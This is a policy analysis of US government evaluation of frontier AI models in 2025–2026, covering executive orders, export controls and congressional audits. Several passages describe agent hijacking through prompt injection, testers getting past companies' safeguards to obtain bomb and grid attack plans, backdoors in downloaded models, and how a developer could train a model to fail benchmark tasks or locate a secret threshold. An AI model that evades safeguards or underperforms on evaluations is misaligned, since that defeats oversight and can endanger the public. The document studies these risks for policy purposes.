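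Suppose the water utility's AI maintenance assistant reads 1,000 outside documents a year, and one in 10,000 contains an attacker's instructions. The assistant would encounter an attack once every ten years on average. If attacks succeed 11 percent of the time, the utility can expect a successful hijacking about once in 91 years. If they succeed 81 percent of the time, it can expect one about every 12 years. This sevenfold difference in risk is a good reason to run the test.

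But the document figure is invented, and nobody has data to replace it. If one document in 100 carried an attack, the utility would face ten attacks a year, and even the weaker method would succeed about once a year. Uncertainty about the attackers can therefore matter more than everything a tester learns about the model, and the 81 percent is not the chance that a hijacker will attack.

The case for testing is stronger when a model fails. If a version without safeguards cannot complete a step in an attack, even when experts try to get the best out of it, the model adds little to the danger from that step. The government can conclude this without knowing how many attackers there are or what they intend. But it has to be sure that the experts tried hard enough, and the jump from 11 to 81 percent shows how easily they might not have.

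Intent also depends partly on ability. People who would never have attempted a difficult attack may try an easy one, so an official who waited for evidence of intent might get it only after the model was in general use. Early warning justifies testing before release, provided that someone then completes the rest of the assessment. The center has moved somewhat closer to a full assessment by drafting guidance on how to measure uplift, which would include the user in the test. According to NIST, the public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

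### Changes to products, purchasing and rules

The testing had its clearest effects on products. In July 2025 the center worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and found two new weaknesses in the software. Its testers first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to exploit them by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions it would have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

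The case also bears on the debate over whether attackers will prefer ordinary cyber attacks or attacks on the model, because here neither was enough alone. A team that tested only the model would have missed the weaknesses in the software, and might have dismissed them if it had tested only the software.

Anthropic made larger changes. Government testers found several ways around the software that screens its models' inputs and outputs, and the company patched some of these individually. One attack exposed a more general weakness, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Its account usually treats the American and British testers as one group, so how much the center contributed is uncertain. Both companies also chose what to disclose and had reason to pick problems they had fixed. Still, these are specific repairs to widely used products, and no one can point to similar repairs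 that came from the Directorate's 2023 study or the sector assessments.

The center signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's main buying agency. NIST says the agreement supports evaluating models at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. Agencies could then base purchasing decisions on test results, but no published example shows an agency rejecting a model because of them. The ban on DeepSeek in Defense Department systems came less than three months after the center's critical evaluation. The timing suggests a possible link, but the ban does not depend on test results.

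By May 2026, the evaluations had not led to a binding rule. Companies did not have to submit their models, and a poor result did not prevent a release. The White House could still apply informal pressure. After Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems, the White House opposed the company's plan to give 70 more organizations access. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that officials cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, but it does not connect that opposition to any test by the center.

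Mythos also set off a dispute over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the three new agreements within days of posting it. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found the page missing on May 11, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The national cyber director had meanwhile proposed a separate model-testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. The following month, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the Commerce center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

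Uren argued that the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not control it, because the NSA knows a great deal about hacking but much less about biological or chemical weapons. The same reasoning led to the creation of TRAINS in 2024, and it still looks sound. But the taskforce only let agencies share expertise and had no power to decide which of them was in charge.

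## The June 2026 order and the move to classified testing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which settled part of the dispute over who should judge AI models. The order had the NSA's director decide how good at hacking a model must be to need special handling, and it classified the tests behind that decision. The Commerce Department, whose center had run the earlier unclassified evaluations, kept only a consulting role. Ten days after the order, Commerce used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, weeks before the new tests were due.

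### The abandoned signing in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. He postponed the ceremony hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* reports that he disliked the text and said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

The order Trump signed in June was not very different from the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it more widely, down from 90 in the draft, though some industry officials had wanted 14. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs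 Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed order also has the agencies consult NIST's director through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly.

The administration had revoked the previous president's AI order on its first day, but by June 2026 it was asking to see models before their release. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order does not mention any model or cite any test, so its text does not show how much evidence the White House had.

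### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until August 1 to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. The agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

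The order does not describe the tests. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, the threshold is 60, and a model solves 62. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking that concerns the NSA, the standard error of the score is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. The model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 52 to 72 percent, so nobody could be confident that it was above the threshold. A benchmark of 400 tasks would halve the error. But more tasks would not help if the testers had failed to get the best out of the model, which the Commerce center's hijacking tests had shown to be a serious problem.

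The threshold is also based only on ability, so a model that criminals can easily obtain could get the same score as one its developer guards closely.

### The 30-day window

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

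The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. A developer might give a model to the government on March 1, to selected banks and power companies on March 31, and to everyone else some weeks later. The order sets no length for the second stage, so the whole process could take much longer than 30 days. It could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and the order does not let the government require any of that time.

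The order does not set criteria for trusted partners either. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered market, in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors. A water utility, for example, would have good reason to want early access so it could look for flaws in its own systems before criminals had the same model, but it could not learn from the order how to apply.

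The Congressional Research Service said dangerous models could escape useful review if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the problem. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target for attackers.

### Directives and software repairs

Other parts of the order deal with defense. Section 2(c) gave CISA 30 days to release binding operational directives and other guidance. These were to speed up the protection of civilian agencies' computers, expand services that use AI for defense, and help others, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools. The tools can include covered frontier models, which the order treats as dangerous.

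Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with voluntary participation by AI companies and infrastructure operators. If two companies' models find the same flaw in the software that runs the utility's pumps, the clearinghouse is meant to keep the companies' scans from interfering with each other, confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and help distribute the repair. This could be very useful if AI finds flaws faster than software makers can fix them.

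Funding and legal risk are both obstacles for the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the department's 2027 budget. Ropes & Gray notes that a court could later demand the information companies share, although a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some of it.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including through AI agents.

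### Energy's role and the missing laboratories

The order does not name the Directorate, the national laboratories or the Energy Department, even though that department took part in earlier model tests. The section on model testing provides for their involvement only through a general instruction to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

Energy has a larger part in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued three days later. Energy, the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to form partnerships with willing companies by early October to protect advanced AI. The partners might share intelligence about threats, attack models together to find weaknesses, vet staff and improve data center security. The memorandum lists "malicious distillation" among the dangers, in which someone copies a model's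 abilities by training another model on its answers. This is close to model extraction in NIST's catalogue.

The Energy Department also had to help plan secure computing facilities for national security work, including a test range for AI if money was available. Its Genesis Mission, a program for applying AI to science, was to develop national security uses of AI. The department had only a coordinating role in a joint strategy on risk led by the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The memorandum assigned the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to write the standard methods for testing AI in national security, and Energy had no assigned part in that work.

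The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which had directed Energy in October 2024 to build the capability to test models for nuclear risks. The new memorandum does not prevent Energy from continuing that work, and a classified annex due in September may cover it. Without the public instruction, however, the laboratories' part in testing depends more on what Energy and other agencies choose to ask of them.

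### The export-control action of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The company had to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, to whom the rule did not apply.

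*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), written by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the action "unprecedented." The government cited security concerns. Amazon researchers had identified a cybersecurity risk in the models, and Anthropic added safeguards against it during the negotiations that followed. On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected government organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1.

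Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because users could get similar abilities from other models. This would explain why it ended so quickly, but Commerce may also have got the safeguards it wanted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was more suspicious of the government's motives. It pointed to a long dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, and doubted that officials were seriously alarmed by Fable 5. The dispute doesn't show that the security concern was false, and Amazon's finding suggests there was at least something to fix.

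The NSA's benchmark was not due until August 1, so Commerce could not have relied on the new threshold when it wrote to Anthropic in June. The government took its strongest action against any AI model before the process it had designed to identify dangerous models was in place.

The shutdown was also a security problem for customers. If the water utility had built its maintenance assistant on Fable 5, it would have lost the assistant for almost three weeks without any attack. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, American developers' main products "can be suspended with little warning". Utilities would be wise to plan for that as they would for any other supplier failure.

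OpenAI was next to face pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the emerging system as "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He thought officials had dismissed the risks for too long and so had not hired the experts they needed.

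### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with industry staff, including some from the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that were not invited learned nothing, and it was unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

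The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

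Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms of the clearinghouse (known as GOLD EAGLE), the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The table is based on the government's index, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

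| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

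The indexed messages identified partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials had begun approving partners before they finished writing the rules. The officials worked from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

The draft order is the only record the government cited on its legal authority. It dates from three days after the canceled signing and includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The framework may still have a legal basis, since agencies need little authority to accept voluntary help from companies, though they would need much more to make companies wait for permission.

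### Whether this is licensing

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's October 2026 article for Lawfare, nevertheless describes the result as a de facto licensing system. It asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

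This criticism comes from the right as well as from Trump's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June that the order was creating involuntary preapproval of frontier models, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence.

The order's text supports the contrary case. It does not require developers to submit models and sets no penalty for staying out. Commerce's action against Anthropic used separate export powers, which the order neither created nor mentioned. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads Section 3(c) as rejecting an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve drugs before anyone can sell them. But it also points out that a mandatory system would need a benchmark that can identify dangerous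 models, so the order could make licensing easier later.

A licensing system needs a rule that a company must get permission, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. In June, Anthropic faced all three for its foreign users, because Commerce had imposed a license requirement on two of its models. OpenAI's position was less clear. It accepted limits at the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products, which made the request harder to treat as voluntary.

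"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened in June 2026. The evidence that it became a lasting system is weaker. The withheld messages suggest that officials were still clearing partners by name in mid-September, but they are records of approvals, and the index lists no refusals. If a company ignored the framework and released a powerful model, good evidence of whether the framework was voluntary would be whether the government left the company alone or sent it an export-control letter.

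Ropes & Gray takes a middle position. It expects that a voluntary system with broad participation could become a standard that companies feel unable to ignore. This could happen even without threats from officials, because insurers and customers might start asking whether a model had been through the government's review.

### The Commerce testing center since June

Commerce's testing center published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after the model's release on June 16, but then stopped publishing its evaluations as the classified process took shape. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

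The center had also lost two directors. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director. The center's budget of $10 million a year would be small for an office that tested every leading model.

CAISI got its newest name, CAISSI, because Trump ordered officials at the end of September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The center had been renamed by November 8, when the Associated Press wrote that it had used its old name "until recently". Its duties appear to have changed little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives it the task of leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

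The center's informal reporting to a White House office could have a larger effect. Critics told the AP that political officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen together, since a better-funded center might test more models and tell the public less about them.

Without published findings, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the center has reached a conclusion or whether an official has changed one.

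### What needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to classify the tests themselves. If the tasks were public, developers could train models on them, as they can with any public benchmark. Some tasks might involve unpatched flaws in real software. Others might reveal what the NSA knows about hacking, or which American systems it thinks are weakest.

It is less clear whether the threshold should be secret. A developer that knew the threshold was 60 out of 100 might train a model to score 59, either by limiting what the model could do or by teaching it to fail certain tasks. Secrecy makes this harder, but developers may gradually work out the threshold because the framework lets them ask whether a model qualifies. A company that could estimate its models' scores could use each answer to narrow the range. With five well-chosen models, it could in principle halve a 100-point range five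 times and locate the threshold to within about 3 points. Secrecy also burdens honest developers, who may not know in advance whether their models will qualify.

Companies can also reasonably keep some information private. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest their competitors and show foreign spies whom to attack. The government said releasing the records it withheld could cause "grave damage to national security".

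These arguments do not apply equally to everything the government has withheld. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but does not require the framework to be secret. Officials could remove any passages that describe tests and still publish the rules on how long a review lasts, what qualifies an organization to be a trusted partner, and how a developer can challenge a decision. They maintain, however, that no part of the 60 pages can be separated and released.

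*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that most staff at the AI companies lack security clearances, so even the people who build a model may not know how the government judges it. This could be unfair to them and also make the model less safe, because engineers can't easily fix a weakness they aren't allowed to hear about. The order partly addresses the problem by allowing the agencies to share assessments with developers, but the agencies decide whether to do so.

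### One agency as author and judge

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu, objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. If the NSA wrote a poor set of tasks, its later results might not reveal the problem, since they would come from the same tasks.

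The order is less clear than this objection implies. It plainly gives the director the decision on the threshold, but the clause on judging individual models provides only that developers can "engage the Federal Government", without naming an agency. Ropes & Gray also reads the order as giving the NSA the final decision on models, and the agencies may well apply it that way, but the unpublished framework probably specifies who decides.

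Choosing the NSA has advantages because it knows more about advanced hacking than any civilian agency and can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers are already doing. The director also has to consult CISA and the White House. But the officials consulted do not repeat the test, and they may have no independent data with which to disagree.

The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, so a model that is unusually good at finding flaws could be valuable to it. That might make the agency slow to share such a model, or eager to designate more models to get early access to them. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have no way to find out. Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers may have a further reason to stay away, because they would be handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

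### Federally funded centers as assessors

Liu proposes putting an outside assessor between the developers and the agencies that make the decision. The Defense Department would choose qualified federally funded research and development centers as assessors, and Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which assessors outside the deciding agencies check a service's security first.

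NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organization does. A utility could then check whether it qualified, and a company could see why a competitor had early access.

These centers are well suited to the work because they already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. They also do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. A commercial testing company might worry that it would lose its next contract with a developer if it reported a harsh result.

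They would be less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A center that relies on the department for most of its income might hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed. The proposal therefore guards better against a developer influencing the results than against an error by the NSA. An assessor's checks would also use up review time. Ten days of checking, for example, would take a third of the 30-day window.

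The Energy Department's laboratories could reduce the first problem. They have cleared staff, and the department is outside the NSA's chain of command. DHS could probably hire a laboratory under Section 309 of the Homeland Security Act to check the benchmark on CISA's behalf. The laboratory could write its own hacking tasks, run them on the same models, and report how often its conclusions differed from the NSA's. The government could publish that figure without revealing the tasks.

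## Audits and proposals from Congress, late 2026

As the executive branch moved its model testing into classified channels, much of the new public evidence came from Congress and its auditors. GAO released the results of a covert test of four chatbots on November 18, 2026, and a broader assessment of AI and cybersecurity two days later. House committees published reports on terrorism and on Chinese models, and members of both chambers had introduced bills that would write some assessment duties into law.

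### GAO's assessment of AI and cybersecurity

GAO's technology assessment covers AI as a weapon and as a means of defense. GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Like the Directorate's 2023 workshop, the assessment uses expert elicitation, which is weak at estimating likelihood, but by 2026 the experts had real incidents to discuss.

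GAO highlights two cases from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attack reportedly compromised several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators found that someone had built a malware laboratory that used AI agents to collect new techniques from security research, test them against different security products, and report the results. Oak Ridge's Photon uses a similar process on AI models for defensive purposes.

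The February attack supports the 2024 sector assessments, in which agencies expected AI to make familiar attacks larger. Good passwords would probably have stopped most of it. The June case is more worrying because good passwords don't protect against malware that its makers have already tested against the victim's security software. GAO took both cases from industry reporting, not from a government evaluation. Companies publish only the attacks they notice and choose to describe, so the two cases aren't evidence of how common either kind of attack is.

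The experts said defenders' problems with AI include poor data, high costs, a shortage of skilled staff, and trouble fitting new tools into old systems. Several also blamed fragmented regulation and too little data sharing. Generative AI can also give attackers another way in. For example, a security tool that reads incoming email may be open to prompt injection.

GAO grouped 16 policy options under four goals. In the hypothetical examples below, the water utility uses an AI program to watch its network for intruders.

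| Goal | Options | One option | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better guidance and practice | 4 | Apply basic protections more consistently | Require a second login check for remote access |
| More research | 3 | Expand AI testing environments | Try the program on a copy of the network first |
| Control of AI tools throughout their use | 7 | Keep a rule-based fallback | Switch to fixed alarm rules if the program fails |
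| A stronger workforce | 2 | Maintain existing security skills | Have staff practice finding an intruder without AI |

Another option is to require a person's approval before an AI tool takes an important defensive action. This would prevent the tool from shutting down the utility's network by mistake, but an automated attack at night could continue while the utility tries to reach a manager. A sensible compromise would be to approve small steps in advance, such as disconnecting one computer, and require approval at the time only for drastic ones.

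GAO calls the options a menu and addresses them to legislators, agencies, standards bodies and industry. That makes them easier to ignore than its 2024 recommendation on infrastructure assessments, which named one official. DHS replied to that recommendation in writing with a deadline, although it then missed the deadline.

### Four chatbots and two attack scenarios

GAO tested the chatbots after Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. GAO usually audits government programs, but in this test its staff acted as attackers. With advice from experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. They identified the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned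 two to each scenario. They did not tell the developers about the test.

Every platform at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO reports that its staff got around these safeguards with common techniques, and that each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The staff checked the plans' feasibility through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. GAO withheld the prompts and working details, and did not reveal which model produced which plan.

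GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans was not new, but says AI assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That would be substantial uplift, but GAO did not measure it, because it had no comparison group attempting the same task with only search engines and books. GAO also concluded that its staff could have caused "grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. The second condition is a large one, because an attacker would still have to get materials, avoid the police and do the work. These obstacles are lower for a conventional bomb than for the biological weapons that DHS studied in 2024.

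GAO ran only one test on each platform. If every platform had the same probability p of producing a plan, the chance of four successes in four tests would be p⁴, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a method that fails about half the time. One success on a single platform is almost no evidence of that platform's success rate. The result still counts against the safeguards, because GAO was testing whether the platforms could produce such plans, and an attacker who failed once could open another account and try again.

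FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. Its representatives described a third of the responses as benign, a third as refusals, and a third as attempts to steer the user toward something less harmful. By that account, almost none of the responses were dangerous, yet GAO still obtained viable plans. The proportions may have been approximate, or GAO's staff may have gotten past the safeguards by building part of a plan from answers that looked harmless one at a time. In the second case, a company would have to judge whole conversations, because a filter that checked each answer separately could pass them all.

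All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, but the claim rests on their word until GAO or someone else repeats the test. Anthropic wrote that it uses several layers of safeguards because it expects attackers to get past any one of them. Those layers did not stop GAO, and neither did the other companies' safeguards. Anthropic also disputed GAO's comparison between the models, and it is right that one run on each of four models, split between two scenarios, cannot rank them.

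A few real cases show that some violent people turn to chatbots for help, which the test could not show. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases don't establish how many attacks would have failed without AI.

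### The Garbarino report on terrorism

The House Homeland Security Committee had already drawn a similar conclusion without running a test. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, released the *25th Anniversary Report* on September 10, the day before the anniversary of the 2001 terrorist attacks, according to Targeted News Service. In *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, the Newsday reporter Billy House (2026) describes the 103-page report as a survey of the threats facing the country, with AI among the most sobering.

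The committee argued that AI had made it easier for "unsophisticated threat actors" to carry out complex attacks. It described plots by people acting alone as a growing concern that had required some shift from tracking organizations to "behavior-centric prevention". It also expected the gap between tools that help an attacker and systems that carry out much of the attack themselves to keep narrowing. GAO's February incident fits the first claim and its June incident fits the last, but neither involved terrorism. Billy House's account mentions no government evaluation behind the committee's claims about AI, and GAO's chatbot test came out two months too late to serve as one.

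The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, did not dispute the threat but objected that the administration was cutting the agencies that would have to respond to it, including CISA. The two parties' concerns are compatible, since a larger threat makes the cuts harder to defend.

### A seventeenth infrastructure sector

In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal for the government to recognize AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The sector would include the leading models and their weights, the chips and data centers that run them, and the systems used to test them.

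The proposal is mainly about attacks on AI systems. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that so many sectors depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread through several of them. Suppose 1,000 utilities each use a different model, and each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that disables it. On average, one utility a year loses its model, and its neighbors can help. If all 1,000 use the same model, with the same chance of an attack, the average is still one loss a year. But all the utilities now lose the model at once, about once in 1,000 years, and no neighbor can help. A popular model may also attract more attackers, which would raise the average.

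This is a good argument for assessing AI across sectors. EPA can count the water utilities that depend on a model, but its water assessment would leave out the hospitals and banks that would lose the same model on the same day. The proposal's recent examples, Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers and Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian retailer Wildberries, show that data centers are exposed to physical attack but offer little evidence about theft or sabotage of the models inside. CyberScoop does not mention a government evaluation as a basis for the proposal.

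Designation as critical infrastructure would give AI companies access to federal services, often free, including help after an incident and early intelligence about threats. It would also bring them under the 2021 law that requires lead agencies to assess their sectors' risks. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects at least the frontier models to be designated one day, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. But he noted that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status, and he predicted a fight over who would lead.

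The existing sector assessments are on hold, so designating AI as a new sector would not soon produce an assessment. Designation might still be worthwhile for the services and contacts it would bring.

### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models with downloadable weights. Moolenaar's committee announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigation covers both "adversarial AI" in the sense of AI from a rival country and an attack on American AI systems. According to findings published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

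The evidence is strongest on how widely American companies use these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures could not have revealed this use. The agencies that struggled to identify uses of AI in their sectors in 2024 faced the same difficulty.

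The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and the government later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model is a file on the customer's computer that its maker cannot switch off or change from abroad. The committees accept that running the model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Replacing a model can still be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one built into a larger system.

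The file may already contain a backdoor, which is a harder problem. The chairmen's fifth finding is that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". NIST's catalogue of attacks supports the general point, since a backdoor can survive later training and stay hidden until its trigger appears. But this makes a clean test result weak evidence for or against a backdoor, and a suspicion of one can never be disproved. The Commerce testing center's published comparisons are more useful to a buyer because they measure particular weaknesses, such as how easily an attacker can hijack an agent.

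*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the investigation's sources as hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from the companies. Part of the case is in a classified annex, so the public cannot evaluate that part. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American models that companies can download. The second measure addresses the reason companies chose Chinese models. Without an affordable alternative, a ban would leave a small utility with a more expensive product or none.

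### Bills that would require assessments

Executive orders created most of the assessments of the past three years, and a new president ended several of them. A statute would be harder to undo. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to make an annual assessment of the threat from "terrorist organizations utilizing generative artificial intelligence applications", as quoted in Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025).

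That wording may be too narrow. Both the Garbarino report and the known shootings point to people acting alone, and an assessment limited to organizations could miss them. A legal duty may also achieve little by itself, as the stalled infrastructure assessments have shown. The bill would be stronger if it required estimates of likelihood, set a publication date, and named an office to do the work, since the DHS office that wrote the 2024 weapons assessment no longer exists.

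GAO may do some of this work in the meantime. In a March 2026 letter, a House subcommittee asked it to review terrorists' use of AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The subcommittee distinguished generative AI, which can produce propaganda cheaply, from agents that could plan and carry out tasks over time with little supervision. Hassan's test did not cover propaganda or agents acting on their own.

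The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, and developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires only participation, so a bad result would not automatically stop a release. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

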